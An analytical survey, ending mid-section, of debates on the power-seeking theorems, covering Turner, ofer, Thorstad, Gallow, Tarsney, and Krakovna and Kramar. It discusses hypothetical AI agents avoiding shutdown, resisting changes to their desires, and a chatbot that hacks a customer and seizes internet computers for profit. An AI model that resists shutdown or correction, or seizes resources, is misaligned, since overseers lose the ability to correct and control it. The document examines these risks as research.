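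ofer was unmoved by the examples, since some very simple goals without any log also fail to favour power-seeking. A constant reward function makes every policy optimal, and it is about as simple as a goal can be.

Turner and ofer mostly don't address each other's arguments. Simple goals are rare among log-dependent goals, as ofer says, but Turner is right that there are still many of them. Under a simplicity prior, the result depends on the total weight of these simple log-dependent goals compared with that of the goals that ignore the log, which neither Turner nor ofer estimates.

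Suppose that in the small world the agent's goal is about the log alone with probability *q*, and that each first action is optimal equally often under such goals. If the remaining goals don't depend on the log and have IID rewards over the original states, survival is optimal with probability 0.8 − 0.3*q*. In a world where survival leads to many more outcomes, the probability is close to 1 − *q*/2, which falls to 0.6 only when goals about the log have about 80% of the total weight. A smaller share weakens the tendency to survive but doesn't remove it, unless goals that reward dying have shorter descriptions in the language than goals that reward surviving.

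Turner told ofer that we should still expect instrumental convergence in practice because the goals we might give an agent are highly structured, and he suggested a simplicity prior as a first approximation to that structure. But when discussing the pixel example, he expected that such a prior wouldn't qualitatively change his conclusion about goals over actions and observations, because simple goals can make any sequence of actions optimal. The first expectation requires a small *q* and the second a large one, and a simplicity prior doesn't determine *q* until someone chooses the language used to measure simplicity.

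## Whether a detailed model of the physical world removes the result

An action log is an odd thing to put in a model, but ofer argued that a model can record the agent's actions without one. If a state lists the position of every atom, it includes the traces those actions leave. A student who goes to the library before the gym leaves different fingerprints and moves the air differently from one who goes to the gym first. The diagram is then a tree again, which ofer attributed to the complexity of the state.

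ofer later gave a more exact condition. If someone could infer the complete action history from every state the agent can reach, the world already contains a log, and actions at the same depth of the tree lead to equal POWER under IID rewards.

That condition isn't quite sufficient if outcomes are partly random. Suppose an agent sends two messages, each of type *a* or type *b*, and the final state always reveals which ones it sent. If the first message is *a*, each possible second message leads to one certain final state. If the first is *b*, the reader's reaction is unpredictable, so each second message leads to one of two final states with equal probability. With uniform IID rewards and γ near 1, POWER is 2/3 after *a* and 37/60 (about 0.617) after *b*. Starting with *a* is optimal with probability 71/120 (about 0.59). ofer's equality therefore requires a deterministic world, or one where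 chance works the same way after every action.

### The sales chatbot in two models

ofer's sales chatbot, whose state is all the text so far, handles one customer per episode. ofer asked whether that text includes messages the chatbot sends after the customer has closed the browser window. If it does, the chatbot can go on choosing messages for ever, and driving the customer away costs it no options. Turner saw no problem with the constant POWER that results, because no behaviour helps with most goals in such a world. If the text stops when the customer leaves, rude messages lead to fewer final texts and the equality disappears.

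When ofer objected that such a chatbot might still manipulate a customer to gain resources, Turner thought ofer had switched models. In the text-only model, nobody can shut the chatbot down, and it has no use for resources because they appear in neither its state nor the transition probabilities. Adding shutdown and resources to the model produces a different diagram, and POWER changes accordingly.

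ofer had in fact been imagining a model of something like Earth, with a list of atomic coordinates as the state and the laws of physics as the transition function, and later apologised for the misleading first description. To avoid the question of what happens when the chatbot's own computer breaks down, ofer took the computer out of the world and let the chatbot's text appear somewhere in it by magic at each step.

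Turner replied that the atom-level model is isomorphic to the text-only model, so optimal policies have the same tendencies in both. The agent picks a string at each step and every sequence of strings leads to its own state, so one can pair each arrangement of atoms with the sequence that produces it. Nothing that happens to people or computers in the atom-level world affects which strings the agent can write next. If optimal agents tended to take over the world in the atom-level model, they would also tend to write the matching strings in the text-only model. Turner found that conclusion absurd and called the argument "knock-down".

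ofer's answer kept to a reward for the customer's payments. Imagine a message that hacks the customer and starts a process that seizes most of the computers on the internet, all to secure the largest possible payments. If such a message exists, ofer said, every optimal policy either sends it or does something at least as profitable. Turner pointed out that this is true of any message at all, and ofer agreed. The argument needs the further premise that seizing the world's resources brings in more money than honest selling does.

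Turner also asked what risks such a chatbot could face, since nobody can stop it from writing. In ofer's example, a chatbot makes trillions of dollars appear as payments to its company, until someone at the bank notices and shuts down the compromised system. The payments then stop, although the chatbot can still write any text. So an agent that can never lose an action can still have a reason to prevent interference if its reward depends on something other people can undo.

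### What each of them meant by instrumental convergence

Pairing the states of two models also pairs their reward functions, which limits what Turner's argument can prove. Suppose the chatbot sends ten messages, each of one of two types, so there are 1,024 possible transcripts, and the eight that begin with a particular seven messages lead to a takeover. Under IID rewards over the final states, the best transcript is one of those eight with probability 8/1,024, or 1/128. The probability is the same whether the final states are texts or arrangements of atoms, and it is the same for the eight transcripts that begin with any other seven messages.

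Suppose that every goal is to maximise some physical quantity, such as money in an account or the number of paperclips, and that a takeover produces more of each quantity than anything else does. The probability is then 1 in the atom-level model. It is also 1 in the text-only model after the goals are translated, because each goal becomes a reward function over texts that is highest for one of the same eight transcripts. The tendency to take over seems absurd in the text-only model only if one assumes that goals there are arbitrary preferences about texts.

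Turner's argument does refute ofer's suggestion that the usual reasons to expect instrumental convergence apply because the world is complicated and contains many actors. In this model, those features alone do not make any message more attractive under most reward functions.

Turner counts a takeover as instrumentally convergent only if most reward functions favour it, whereas ofer relied on Bostrom's looser "wide range of final goals". *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defines three notions of instrumental convergence of different strengths, so a situation can meet one definition and not another. It also argues that such results are more likely to predict behaviour if agents have opportunities to gain absolute or near-absolute power. ofer's hacking message gives a chatbot that wants money that kind of opportunity. In Turner's tree, however, the message gives the chatbot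 no options it would otherwise lack.

### A security camera and an action logger

When ofer compared the action logger to a security camera, Turner replied that the two differ once an explosion has destroyed the robot. The camera then films the same wreckage whatever the agent "chooses" next, while the logger still records those choices.

A camera can even strengthen the tendency to survive. Suppose a robot can destroy itself on its first move or make ten further moves, each to the left room or the right room. If the final state includes only which room the robot is in, survival can lead to two final states and destruction to one, so survival is optimal with probability 2/3 under IID rewards and γ near 1. If the final state also includes the camera's recording of all ten moves, survival can lead to 1,024 final states and destruction still leads to one, so the probability rises to 1,024/1,025.

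In this respect, a list of atoms is more like the camera than the logger. A working robot disturbs the atoms around it, but after the explosion its formal actions move nothing and so leave no trace. Atom-level detail therefore produces ofer's tree only if the modeller also assumes that the agent's output reaches the world whatever happens to the agent, as ofer did by having the text appear by magic.

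ofer accepted a large part of this. Where an agent can lose its ability to influence the world, ofer wrote, POWER can generally be expected to go with keeping that ability, and the diagram is never a tree with equal branching, however complex the world is. ofer's remaining claim was that many real problems are like this but not all of them.

To defend the logger, ofer proposed replacing the dead robot with one whose moving parts are sealed in a box. The robot's actions still leave traces inside the box but affect nothing outside it. ofer considered this robot equivalent to a dead one if the box is a small enough part of the world.

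Suppose a robot makes ten two-way choices, either inside the box or outside it, and each sequence of choices produces a different arrangement. Each case has 1,024 final states, so staying out of the box is optimal with probability 1/2 under IID rewards. Most people would say that the sealed robot has lost nearly all its power, so ofer's example shows that IID POWER can leave out something important, because the IID distribution gives the contents of the box as much weight as the rest of the world. If goals depend only on what is outside, all the sealed robot's choices lead to the same outcome, and staying out is optimal with probability 1,024/1,025.

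### Does reversibility preserve the history?

ofer also appealed to a feature of physics. In any deterministic, time-reversible world, ofer claimed, one can infer the action history from the state, except where several actions cause the same transition. Turner says something similar in his notes on the pixel example, where he writes that reversible dynamics and full observability together give each action history its own state at every time step.

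A ring of twelve positions is a counterexample, at least in the ordinary sense of "reversible". At each step, the agent moves one position to the left or right. The current position and the last move always determine the previous position, and the two moves available from any position lead to different places. But moving left and then right returns the agent to its starting position, as does moving right and then left. After ten moves, there are 1,024 possible histories but only six possible positions.

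ofer's claim needs a stronger condition, under which the new state alone reveals both the previous state and the action. In other words, no two pairs of a state and an action may lead to the same new state. If the agent has |A| actions in each of |S| states, this requires:

```
|S| × |A| ≤ |S|
```

No finite world with two or more actions can satisfy this condition in every state. A finite tree satisfies it only until the branches end, because all actions have the same effect there.

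ofer's conclusion nevertheless holds on the ring, for a different reason. If every action in a finite deterministic world is reversible in the ring's sense, repeating any action often enough brings the agent back to where it was. The agent can therefore return to any earlier state, so no move costs it a long-run outcome. POWER in the limit as γ approaches 1 is then equal before and after every move, for any reward distribution. Such a world has no terminal state that the agent can enter from elsewhere, so it cannot represent shutdown as the theorems do.

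But returning could take up to 2^100 steps in a world with 2^100 states, or about 40 trillion years at a billion steps per second. For an agent with a discount rate of 0.99, a wreck that reassembles itself after that long is effectively permanent. While the robot is in pieces, all its formal actions have the same effect, and ofer's own claim makes an exception for that case. At ordinary discount rates, agents can therefore still have a strong tendency to avoid destruction even if physics is reversible.

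### How long can histories stay distinct?

Even without reversibility, a finite world can keep only a limited number of histories distinct. With two actions available at each step, there are 2^*n* possible histories after *n* steps, so a world with 2^100 states can give each history its own state for at most 100 steps. With 100,000 actions, the limit is six steps.

A model that lists every atom can record far more past choices. One bit for each atom in 20 grams of carbon gives about 10^24 bits, enough in principle to record a billion two-way choices per second for 30 million years. The limit on how much history a state can record therefore doesn't refute ofer's argument over any practical period. It does matter for the main theorems, which let γ approach 1 while the set of states stays fixed. Over an unlimited run, different histories must eventually lead to the same state, and the result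 depends on which ones do.

The sealed box reaches its limit much sooner. Suppose its contents have only 1,024 possible arrangements, and the robot makes 20 two-way choices instead of ten. A robot outside can reach 2^20 final states, or about a million, while the sealed robot can reach at most 1,024. Staying out is then optimal with probability at least 1,024/1,025, even if every arrangement in the box gets its own IID reward. To make the comparison with death convincing, ofer needed a small box, but a smaller box can record fewer of the robot's choices.

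### Text generation as a tree

Language models are a real case in which the state is a record of past actions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes text generation as an MDP with deterministic transitions, in which each action appends one token, a word or part of a word, to the text. In *From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024), the state likewise consists of all the tokens so far, and a special end token leads to a terminal state. Different token sequences therefore never lead to the same state. Researchers use this model for training, so ofer's tree has a use beyond attacking the theorems.

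However, the end token makes the tree uneven. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) also sets a maximum length and gives the reward only when the model produces the end token. None of these works counts the reward functions for which stopping is best, so the following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose there are two ordinary tokens, *x* and *y*, and a text can be at most two ordinary tokens long. There are seven possible final texts, with IID rewards.

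| First action | Possible final texts | Probability that the action is optimal |
|---|---|---|
| End | The empty text | 1/7 |
| *x* | *x*, *xx*, *xy* | 3/7 |
| *y* | *y*, *yx*, *yy* | 3/7 |

Writing something is optimal with probability 6/7, but the two tokens are equally likely to be the optimal first token. If the model has to write exactly two tokens, four texts remain, and each first token is optimal with probability 1/2. If the model can stop early and has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the low end of the range in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, stopping immediately is optimal for only about one reward function in a billion.

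These probabilities leave out a penalty that *Knowing When to Quit* includes for departing from a reference model. With the penalty, the optimal policy spreads its probability over many texts, and it stops early more often if the reference model does.

In this MDP, keeping options open only means not ending the text yet. The count does not favor writing about any particular topic, let alone deceiving anyone. It is also unrelated to keeping the computer running, because the model has no transition for a server losing power mid-sentence.

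### An agent outside its own world

The text tree and ofer's atom-level model both place the agent outside the world. It sends its output in, but nothing in the world can change the machinery that produces the output. Turner said that such an agent "can't gain or lose power", because the environment can't affect its capabilities or the actions available to it. This description is fair, but the model leaves out much of what the shutdown debate is about. Because the computer is outside the world, nobody can cut the agent's power, edit its program or replace its goal, and the agent can't copy itself to another machine for safety.

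The number of final states the chatbot can reach changes if the model makes its output depend on the computer that runs it. Suppose that one of the chatbot's two possible first messages alarms the operator, who unplugs the server for good. After the other message, the chatbot makes nine more two-way choices and can reach 512 final states. After the alarming one, its choices have no effect, so it can reach only one. Avoiding the alarm is optimal with probability 512/513 under IID rewards, compared with 1/2 in a model where the text keeps appearing after the server is unplugged. Both models can list every atom on Earth, but they differ in whether the agent's output depends on any of those atoms.

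ofer called it an interesting point that states from which the agent can prevent its computer from being turned off might have more POWER, but still regarded the agent's place in the world as an unresolved problem. A machine that takes a complete list of atoms as its input would need to store a description of every atom in its own memory, along with everything else. Real agents observe much less. Turner notes that without full observability, reversible dynamics are not enough to remove instrumental convergence. In his pixel example, goals about the images still favour survival, even if the atoms elsewhere keep a perfect record.

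Turner was fairly confident that POWER would give sensible answers once someone found a suitable model of an agent whose computer is part of the world. Neither he nor ofer worked out such a model in their exchange.

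## Whether a count of states counts real alternatives

Even if an agent's hardware determines which states it can tell apart, the agent may have no reason to prefer one of them to another. Thorstad bases an objection on this possibility. He takes Turner and colleagues' example of a world with two rooms and a single shutdown state, and replaces the shutdown state with a network of states he calls Dreamland. The agent can move between any two Dreamland states in one step, but it can never leave Dreamland. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

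If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent can do in either room. The theorem that compares two actions then implies that entering Dreamland tends to be optimal over entering a room, at every discount rate. If the agent can also stay in any Dreamland state, three states are enough, one to arrive in and two to match the inner states of the right room.

With uniform IID rewards and γ near 1, the original shutdown state is the best destination with probability 0.24. A Dreamland is best with probability 0.49 if it has three states, 0.76 if it has ten, and 0.97 if it has a hundred.

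Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with two possible answers, each with a problem. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then designers could remove the threat by telling agents about Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would notice how similar the Dreamland states are and value them similarly. But then, he argues, they can't infer much from shutdown being a single state in a model.

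### If most agents would enter

Turner's reply about interfaces deals with the claim that an existing off switch leads to a Dreamland, because the switched-off agent has no inputs that distinguish the supposed states and no actions that move it between them. But engineers could build a Dreamland by writing a program that keeps running, gets a different input for each internal process and chooses which process runs next. This would change the world and not just its description, so Turner would have to accept what the theorem implies about this Dreamland.

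Accepting it has a drawback because of a requirement that Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, calls threat durability. He argues that to show that artificial agents pose a significant existential risk, one has to show that the threat can't easily be fixed, not just that some route to disaster exists.

However, Dreamland works as a fix only if goals vary independently across its states, and designers usually want a machine to get something done. A machine that maximises the number of paperclips in a warehouse gets no paperclips by counting sheep, so it stays out however many states Dreamland has. Dreamland would mostly attract agents with goals that nobody would want to assign. This weakens Thorstad's first option but helps his wider case, since the same objection applies to counting arbitrary goals that favour the rooms.

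An agent in Dreamland is also still switched on. If the operators can cut its power there, a Dreamland of ten states gains an "off" state, and by the same count, staying on is best for 10/11 of the ways to arrange different rewards. Dreamland would therefore not make agents accept shutdown. It would be safe only if nothing the agent did there, including protecting its power supply, could affect anyone outside. Thorstad claims only that agents who can't be induced to shut down could be induced to count sheep.

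### If the agent would value the states alike

Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the second answer. If all the Dreamland states share one reward, Dreamland is the best destination with probability 0.24, whatever its size.

The rewards only have to be nearly equal. Suppose each Dreamland state's reward differs by at most 0.05 from a common value, which is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Then Dreamland is best with probability at most 0.29, even if it has a billion states. Thorstad is right that the number of states hardly matters once the agent values them similarly.

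But the tendency to avoid shutdown remains. Dreamland is best with probability 0.24, which leaves 0.76 for the rooms, the same as in the original world. This figure depends on goals still distinguishing the places inside the rooms. If every place in a room had the same value, there would be three values to compare, and Dreamland would be best with probability 1/3. If both rooms shared one value, the probability would be 1/2.

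To keep the original conclusion, Turner and colleagues would need a reason why goals should distinguish states outside Dreamland more finely than states inside it. One plausible reason is that what a machine does in a room can affect other things, while the processes in Dreamland are internal and harmless by stipulation. People are more likely to want a machine to deliver medicine than to care which sheep it is counting. But this is a premise about goals, and it doesn't follow from the theorems. Thorstad's second option therefore damages any argument that relies on the theorems alone, though an argument that openly adds this premise could still work.

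Turner had imagined a critic who says that the many versions of shutdown only seem similar to us. Whether two states seem similar to people, whether the agent's input distinguishes them and whether its reward does are separate questions. For example, if a machine's reward is the number of sheep it has counted, its reward at five sheep is very different from its reward at five million, though an operator may see it as just counting sheep in both states.

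Thorstad supposes that a sophisticated agent would see through the ruse, but intelligence alone doesn't guarantee this. Under Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, an agent of any intelligence could have more or less any final goal. It could understand that people regard all sheep-counting as much the same and still prefer one kind to everything else. "Valuing the states similarly" is therefore an assumption about the agent's reward function.

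### Permuting an agent's values

Thorstad also objects to the permutations themselves. He describes an agent in the world with two rooms that values shutdown at 3, the start and the entrance to each room at 0, the two inner states of the left room at 2 each, and the two inner states of the right room at 1 each. This agent shuts itself down, since nothing else is worth 3. Swapping the 3 with one of the 1s produces an agent that goes right, and swapping it with one of the 2s produces an agent that goes left.

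These values can be arranged in 1,680 ways. Under the average-reward criterion, shutdown is best in 321 of them, going into a room is best in 1,210, and the two tie in 149. Thorstad doesn't dispute that staying on is best under most arrangements, but he calls this fact "motivationally inert" because the agent acts only on its own values.

He compares this with his own choice between helping an old lady cross the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives someone who would rather rob her, but he denies that he could easily have turned out that way. He then adds blackmail and murder to the list, at −150 and −500. A crime now ranks best in 18 of the 24 permutations of the four values, up from one of two, yet his chance of committing a crime has hardly changed. So a longer list of bad options can raise the share of permutations that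 favour them without making any of them more likely.

One can reply that the theorems concern agents whose goals are still uncertain, so other possible values do matter. But the share of an orbit is a probability only if one considers each arrangement equally likely. Thorstad thinks an intelligent agent with reasonably good training is much more likely to end up with some arrangements than with others. Thorstad adds in the 2024 paper that a theorem that assumes nothing about designers shows at most that designers should use some judgement.

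Suppose there is a 90% chance that training gives the agent the intended values (3, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 1) and a 10% chance that it gives a random member of their orbit. The probability that the agent strictly prefers to stay on is then 0.1 × 1,210/1,680, or about 7%. Counting the orbit gives the fraction 1,210/1,680, but no reason to accept the 10% or to think that failed training scrambles values at random. A 7% chance might be alarming for a powerful system, though most of the argument for it would have to be about training.

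### The principle of indifference

Under the principle of indifference, someone with no reason to favour any of several possibilities gives them equal probabilities. Philosophers have long known that the resulting probabilities depend on how one divides the possibilities. John Maynard Keynes gives an example in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). Someone who knows nothing about the size of any country has no reason to think a man is more likely to live in France than in Great Britain, or in France than in Ireland. If these three are equally likely, the man is twice as likely to live in the British Isles as in France. But they also have no reason to favour the British Isles over France, which would make those two equally likely.

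IID rewards have a similar effect. In the seven-state world, they make each of the four final states equally likely to have the highest reward. Dividing shutdown into three states that the agent can choose between raises the probability that a shutdown state has the highest reward from 1/4 to 1/2, much as dividing the British Isles into two countries raises their share of the probability.

The parallel with Keynes's example is imperfect. Dividing the British Isles doesn't add any places where the man could live, whereas giving each shutdown state its own reward adds goals that the shorter list couldn't express. Two modellers who get 3/4 and 1/2 may therefore have different beliefs about which goals are possible. Keynes's case is worse because one person with a single state of knowledge gets incompatible answers.

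Keynes proposed not to apply the principle of indifference when one of the possibilities can be split into further possibilities of the same form. Turner's appeal to the interface is similar, since it splits states only as far as the agent can tell them apart from its input. But the delivery machine's owner could have goals that require more splitting than that, or less.

The orbit theorems hold for every starting distribution and assign no probabilities to its permutations, so they don't assume indifference. A reader assumes indifference when moving from "most members of the orbit" to "probably", because this step gives each member equal weight. That conclusion then depends on how one divides the possibilities, as it does with IID rewards.

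### Gallow's random desires

Philosophers have also studied random goals without using MDPs. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and asks what we could predict about her choices if we knew nothing about her desires. He represents a desire as a number for each way the world might turn out, which he calls a world. His probability distribution over these numbers meets three conditions:

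- Every world has the same expected number.
- The distribution for each world is symmetric around that mean.
- The numbers for different worlds are independent.

Gallow proves that in a one-off decision, Sia is as likely to prefer any act *A* to any act *B* as to prefer *B* to *A*. This is compatible with Turner's result, though it sounds like the opposite. In the seven-state world, Sia is as likely to prefer state 6 to shutdown as shutdown to state 6. Going right is optimal more often only because it leads to three alternatives like state 6.

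With three or more acts, the chance that a given act is the best of all can vary. Gallow shows this under the stronger assumption that the numbers are IID and follow a normal distribution. The spread of Sia's possible expected utilities for *A* is then proportional to:

```
‖P_A‖ = √( sum over all worlds W of P_A(W)² )
```

P_A(W) is the probability that act *A* leads to world W. The formula gives a spread of 1 for an act with a certain result, about 0.71 for a coin toss between two worlds and 0.1 for a hundred equally likely worlds. An act with a wider spread is more often the best of the available acts, and also more often the worst. Sia is therefore biased towards acts that leave less to chance. In one of Gallow's examples, three acts have probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29% of being the best. He also proves that in a choice between *n* acts, each has a probability of at least 1/2^(*n*−1)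 of being the best, which is 25% for three acts.

Both results assume what Gallow calls a grand-world decision, in which no world can result from two different acts. ofer's tree also has this feature. Gallow defends the assumption by arguing that real agents may care how they reach a result. An agent that wants to calculate digits of π may not want to take time off to disempower humanity, even if doing so would help it later.

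The bias against chance also depends on how finely the modeller divides the worlds. Suppose Sia has three acts, one of which is shutdown, and each has one certain result. She chooses shutdown with probability 1/3. Now suppose the modeller divides shutdown into a hundred equally likely positions of the machine's arm, each with its own independent number. The machine hasn't changed, but shutdown now counts as leaving a lot to chance, so ‖P_A‖ for shutdown falls from 1 to 0.1 and the probability that she chooses it falls to about 0.25.

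The equal odds between any two acts also depend on the symmetry condition. If most worlds have low values and a few have high ones, as in the earlier fourth-root distribution, the value of a single world usually falls below the average. An act that leads to one world for certain then beats an even lottery over a very large number of other worlds only about a third of the time.

Gallow finds two further biases when Sia makes a series of choices. In one example, she can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. If there are ten prizes and their values are IID, waiting is best with probability 9/10, because she can get nine of the ten prizes only by waiting. Turner's theorem relies on the same mechanism. The result holds whether Sia commits to a complete plan at the start or predicts what she will want to do later.

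The remaining bias is towards keeping her current desires. Suppose Sia will choose prize *a* if she lets her desires change, but can choose either *a* or *b* if she keeps them. Two of the three possible outcomes then involve keeping her desires. If the values of the three outcomes are IID, she keeps her desires with probability 2/3.

Gallow denies that a bias towards more choices is a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives the round, she gets the same offer again. Every plan begins with a round of roulette except the one that takes the safe option immediately. If she is equally likely to choose any plan, she is much more likely to play than to take the safe option, so the bias towards more later choices is here a bias towards the option that may kill her.

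Gallow concludes that Bostrom's thesis contains some truth but is mostly false. In a forum discussion of an earlier draft, he said that critics should challenge how he spread probabilities over desires, and asked them which distribution he should use instead. The examples above suggest that critics would also have to say how finely to divide the worlds.

### Ignorance without independence

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* responds to both Gallow and Thorstad. Tarsney agrees that nobody had yet given a satisfactory general proof that power is a convergent instrumental goal, and he tries to supply part of one. He uses finite decision trees, in which an agent makes choices, chance events may occur, and the agent receives utility only from the final outcome.

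He represents ignorance about the agent's goals by a probability distribution over utility functions. He assumes that permuting which outcome gets which utility leaves the distribution unchanged, that every region of possible utility functions has positive probability, and that the agent almost certainly cares about something. Unlike Gallow, he doesn't assume independence or symmetry around a mean.

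Tarsney then defines power through lotteries, which are probability distributions over final outcomes. In the simplest case, one position gives an agent more power than another if the agent can bring about all the same lotteries from it and at least one more. A random agent is then strictly more likely to choose the more powerful position. If the larger set of lotteries extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose the more powerful position.

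These results largely avoid Thorstad's objection to permutations because they don't rely on other possible values. An agent that can still get every lottery it could get before can do at least as well by its actual values. But the results depend on the list of outcomes. Tarsney suggests that survival gives an agent more power than death because, with some idealisation, a survivor could produce the same lottery as a dead agent by doing nothing. If the outcomes record whether the agent is alive, the two lotteries differ, and neither position includes all the lotteries available in the other. In a grand-world decision like Gallow's, such inclusion never occurs.

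Tarsney also considers positions that contain a relabelled copy of another position's lotteries instead of the lotteries themselves, which is closer to Turner's approach. A random agent is then at least as likely to choose the position with more lotteries, but not always more likely. In his example, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between two lotteries over the same outcomes, with probabilities (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). An agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 goes up, and one that prefers outcome 2 goes down and takes the second lottery. These preferences are equally likely, so a random agent is as likely to go up as down, because the first lottery adds to the count but is never the only best choice.

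He also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of every such random agent. Suppose there are ten outcomes. In the first position, the agent can eliminate one outcome and face equal chances of the remaining nine. In the second, it can raise the chance of one outcome to 3/12, with each of the others at 1/12. An agent that finds nine outcomes perfect and one worthless gets an expected utility of 1 in the first position and 11/12 in the second. An agent that finds one outcome perfect and nine worthless gets 1/9 in the first and 1/4 in the second. If we don't know an agent's goals, we can't tell which kind of agent is more likely, so we can't tell which position a random agent will prefer. Gallow's symmetry condition excludes both kinds of distribution.

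Tarsney thinks that near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, makes convergence more predictive. He notes that absolute power may be impossible if one distinguishes outcomes finely enough. Agents that care about their own actions may also be averse to seeking power. But he suggests that, under complete ignorance, such an aversion is no more likely than an attraction, so power-seeking could still be the more likely choice overall.

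Tarsney therefore answers Thorstad only in part. His argument is more general than the MDP theorems, but he says he has not argued that the goals of actual future AI agents will be random or nearly random. Thorstad's objection to permutations targeted that step.

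## Whether the dependence remains for trained agents

Engineers train a network, which may fall well short of optimal or end up pursuing something other than the reward used in training. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) therefore extends the theorems from optimal policies to decision procedures in general, including training processes. Its results don't require rewards for states, but they do require a list of settings that someone could rearrange.

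### Retargetable decision procedures

Turner and Tadepalli describe a decision procedure with a function *f*, where *f*(A | θ) is the probability that the procedure produces an outcome in the set A when its parameters are θ. The parameters might be a reward function over states, or the points a designer awards for collecting different items. For a training process, *f* gives the probability that training produces a policy that reaches A.

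Suppose A contains shutdown and B contains the outcomes that require staying on. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if some rearrangement of the entries in θ turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. The main theorem uses *n* rearrangements that each do this. They must also keep the settings within the set under consideration, and two different rearrangements must never lead to the same new setting. Every orbit then satisfies:

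```
settings that favour B  ≥  n × settings that favour A
```

The proof extends the earlier swapping argument by matching each setting that favours A with *n* settings that favour B, instead of just one. No two settings that favour A share a partner, so at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the settings that favour either side favour B.

The paper's main illustration is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The player starts with five possible actions: up, down, left, right and jump. Suppose the player will die unless it immediately goes down the ladder. If the settings assign a reward to each first action, the procedure picks the action with the highest reward. That action is going down in only a fifth of the possible arrangements of five different rewards, so most settings lead to death. But if the settings assign rewards to final outcomes, most of them favour survival, because a living player can reach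 many more outcomes.

The game, the controls and the danger are the same in both cases. Turner and Tadepalli point out the difference themselves and consider retargetability over actions less worrying but also less useful.

One can split settings as well as states. One of the paper's toy procedures takes a number from 1 to 6 and lets Pac-Man die only if the number is 1, so he survives in five of the six settings. If a designer adds the numbers 7 to 10 and makes them all fatal, he survives in five of ten.

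Still, the new framework makes one part of the problem empirical. For a given training process and a given θ, anyone with enough computing power could repeat the training and measure how often the resulting policies avoid shutdown. The theorem doesn't determine which values of θ engineers will use. Turner's four-step procedure fills the same gap with the forecaster's beliefs.

The evidence about real training methods is also limited. Turner and Tadepalli prove the result for a simple learner that tries the five first actions and estimates their rewards. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room under any of the rewards they consider, so rearranging those rewards can't send it elsewhere. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will be more retargetable. This is plausible for the tasks designers want to set, but that doesn't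 mean designers would ever use most rearrangements of those tasks.

### Rewards built from features

Turner later raised this problem himself. Designers reward things they can observe, such as the dots Pac-Man eats or the touchdowns a football program scores. Most rearrangements of such a reward over individual states would be too complex for anyone to specify. A more realistic reward function adds up a few features of a state, each multiplied by a weight:

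```
R(s) = w1 × feature1(s) + w2 × feature2(s) + ...
```

In the seven-state world, giving each final outcome its own IID weight makes survival best with probability 3/4, as before. If the only feature is whether the agent is alive, and its weight is drawn from a distribution symmetric about zero, the probability falls to 1/2, because a positive weight makes survival best and a negative weight makes shutdown best. The reward no longer distinguishes the three ways of surviving, though they are still separate states.

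Most goals would probably depend on both the particular outcome and whether the agent stays alive. Suppose each outcome has its own value, uniform between 0 and 1, and staying alive adds an amount *w*, uniform between −*c* and *c*. For *c* of at least 1, survival is best with probability 1/2 + 1/(8*c*), which is 0.625 for *c* = 1 and about 0.51 for *c* = 10.

Features can also strengthen the tendency. In one of Turner's examples, an agent can reach two final states by going left and three by going right. With IID rewards for each state, going right is best with probability 3/5. But suppose the reward depends only on whether the agent stands on a triangle, a circle or a star. Only the triangle is on the left, and the other two shapes are on the right, so going right is best for at least 2/3 of the rearrangements of any set of weights.

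In another example, the features are the agent's horizontal and vertical coordinates. Going left leads to the points (−1, 0) and (−1, −1), and going right leads to (1, 0) and (1, 1). Swapping the two coordinates doesn't turn the points on the left into points on the right, so the theorem doesn't apply. The agent always goes right if both weights are positive and always goes left if both are negative. With independent weights that are symmetric about zero, each direction is best half the time.

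The same thing happens in Montezuma's Revenge if the reward depends on the items the player holds. In Turner and Tadepalli's example, a player who stays in the first room can finish with nothing or with a key. A player who explores three more rooms can also finish with a sword, or with a sword and a key. They assume that every item has a positive weight and argue that a player who stays must value the key more than the sword, so swapping the two weights would make the player leave. But an optimal player would always leave, because the sword and key together are worth more than the key alone. The swap therefore matters only if the training process doesn't find a way to get both items.

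If the weights are instead distributed symmetrically about zero, the player needs to leave to get the best inventory only when the sword has a positive weight, which happens half the time. But if each possible final screen had its own independent reward, leaving would almost always be best, because far more final screens are possible in the rest of the temple.

Turner's general answer is to check whether the plausible goals remain plausible after the rearrangement. If every plausible goal that favours shutdown turns into a plausible goal that favours survival, the counting argument works within the set of plausible goals. This is a useful test, but someone still has to say which goals are plausible. Turner thinks our ways of specifying goals are expressive enough for the results to hold in the appropriate situations, though he doesn't prove this.

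### Goals that fit the training data

Training might supply the missing set of goals. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the trained agent's choices in the states it visited are optimal. They assume the agent's goal is picked at random from this set.

In the game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the agent's behaviour fitted both a goal of reaching the coin and a goal of reaching the end. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level.

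Krakovna and Kramar then consider an agent in a state it never visited during training. One action shuts it down, and the others lead to further unvisited states. They argue that rearranging the rewards of unvisited states doesn't change the rewards the agent received in training, so the new goal is compatible with its training. If shutdown was best, swapping the shutdown state's reward with that of a state the agent can keep returning to makes staying on best. With *n* suitable states, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. More states become suitable as the discount rate approaches 1.

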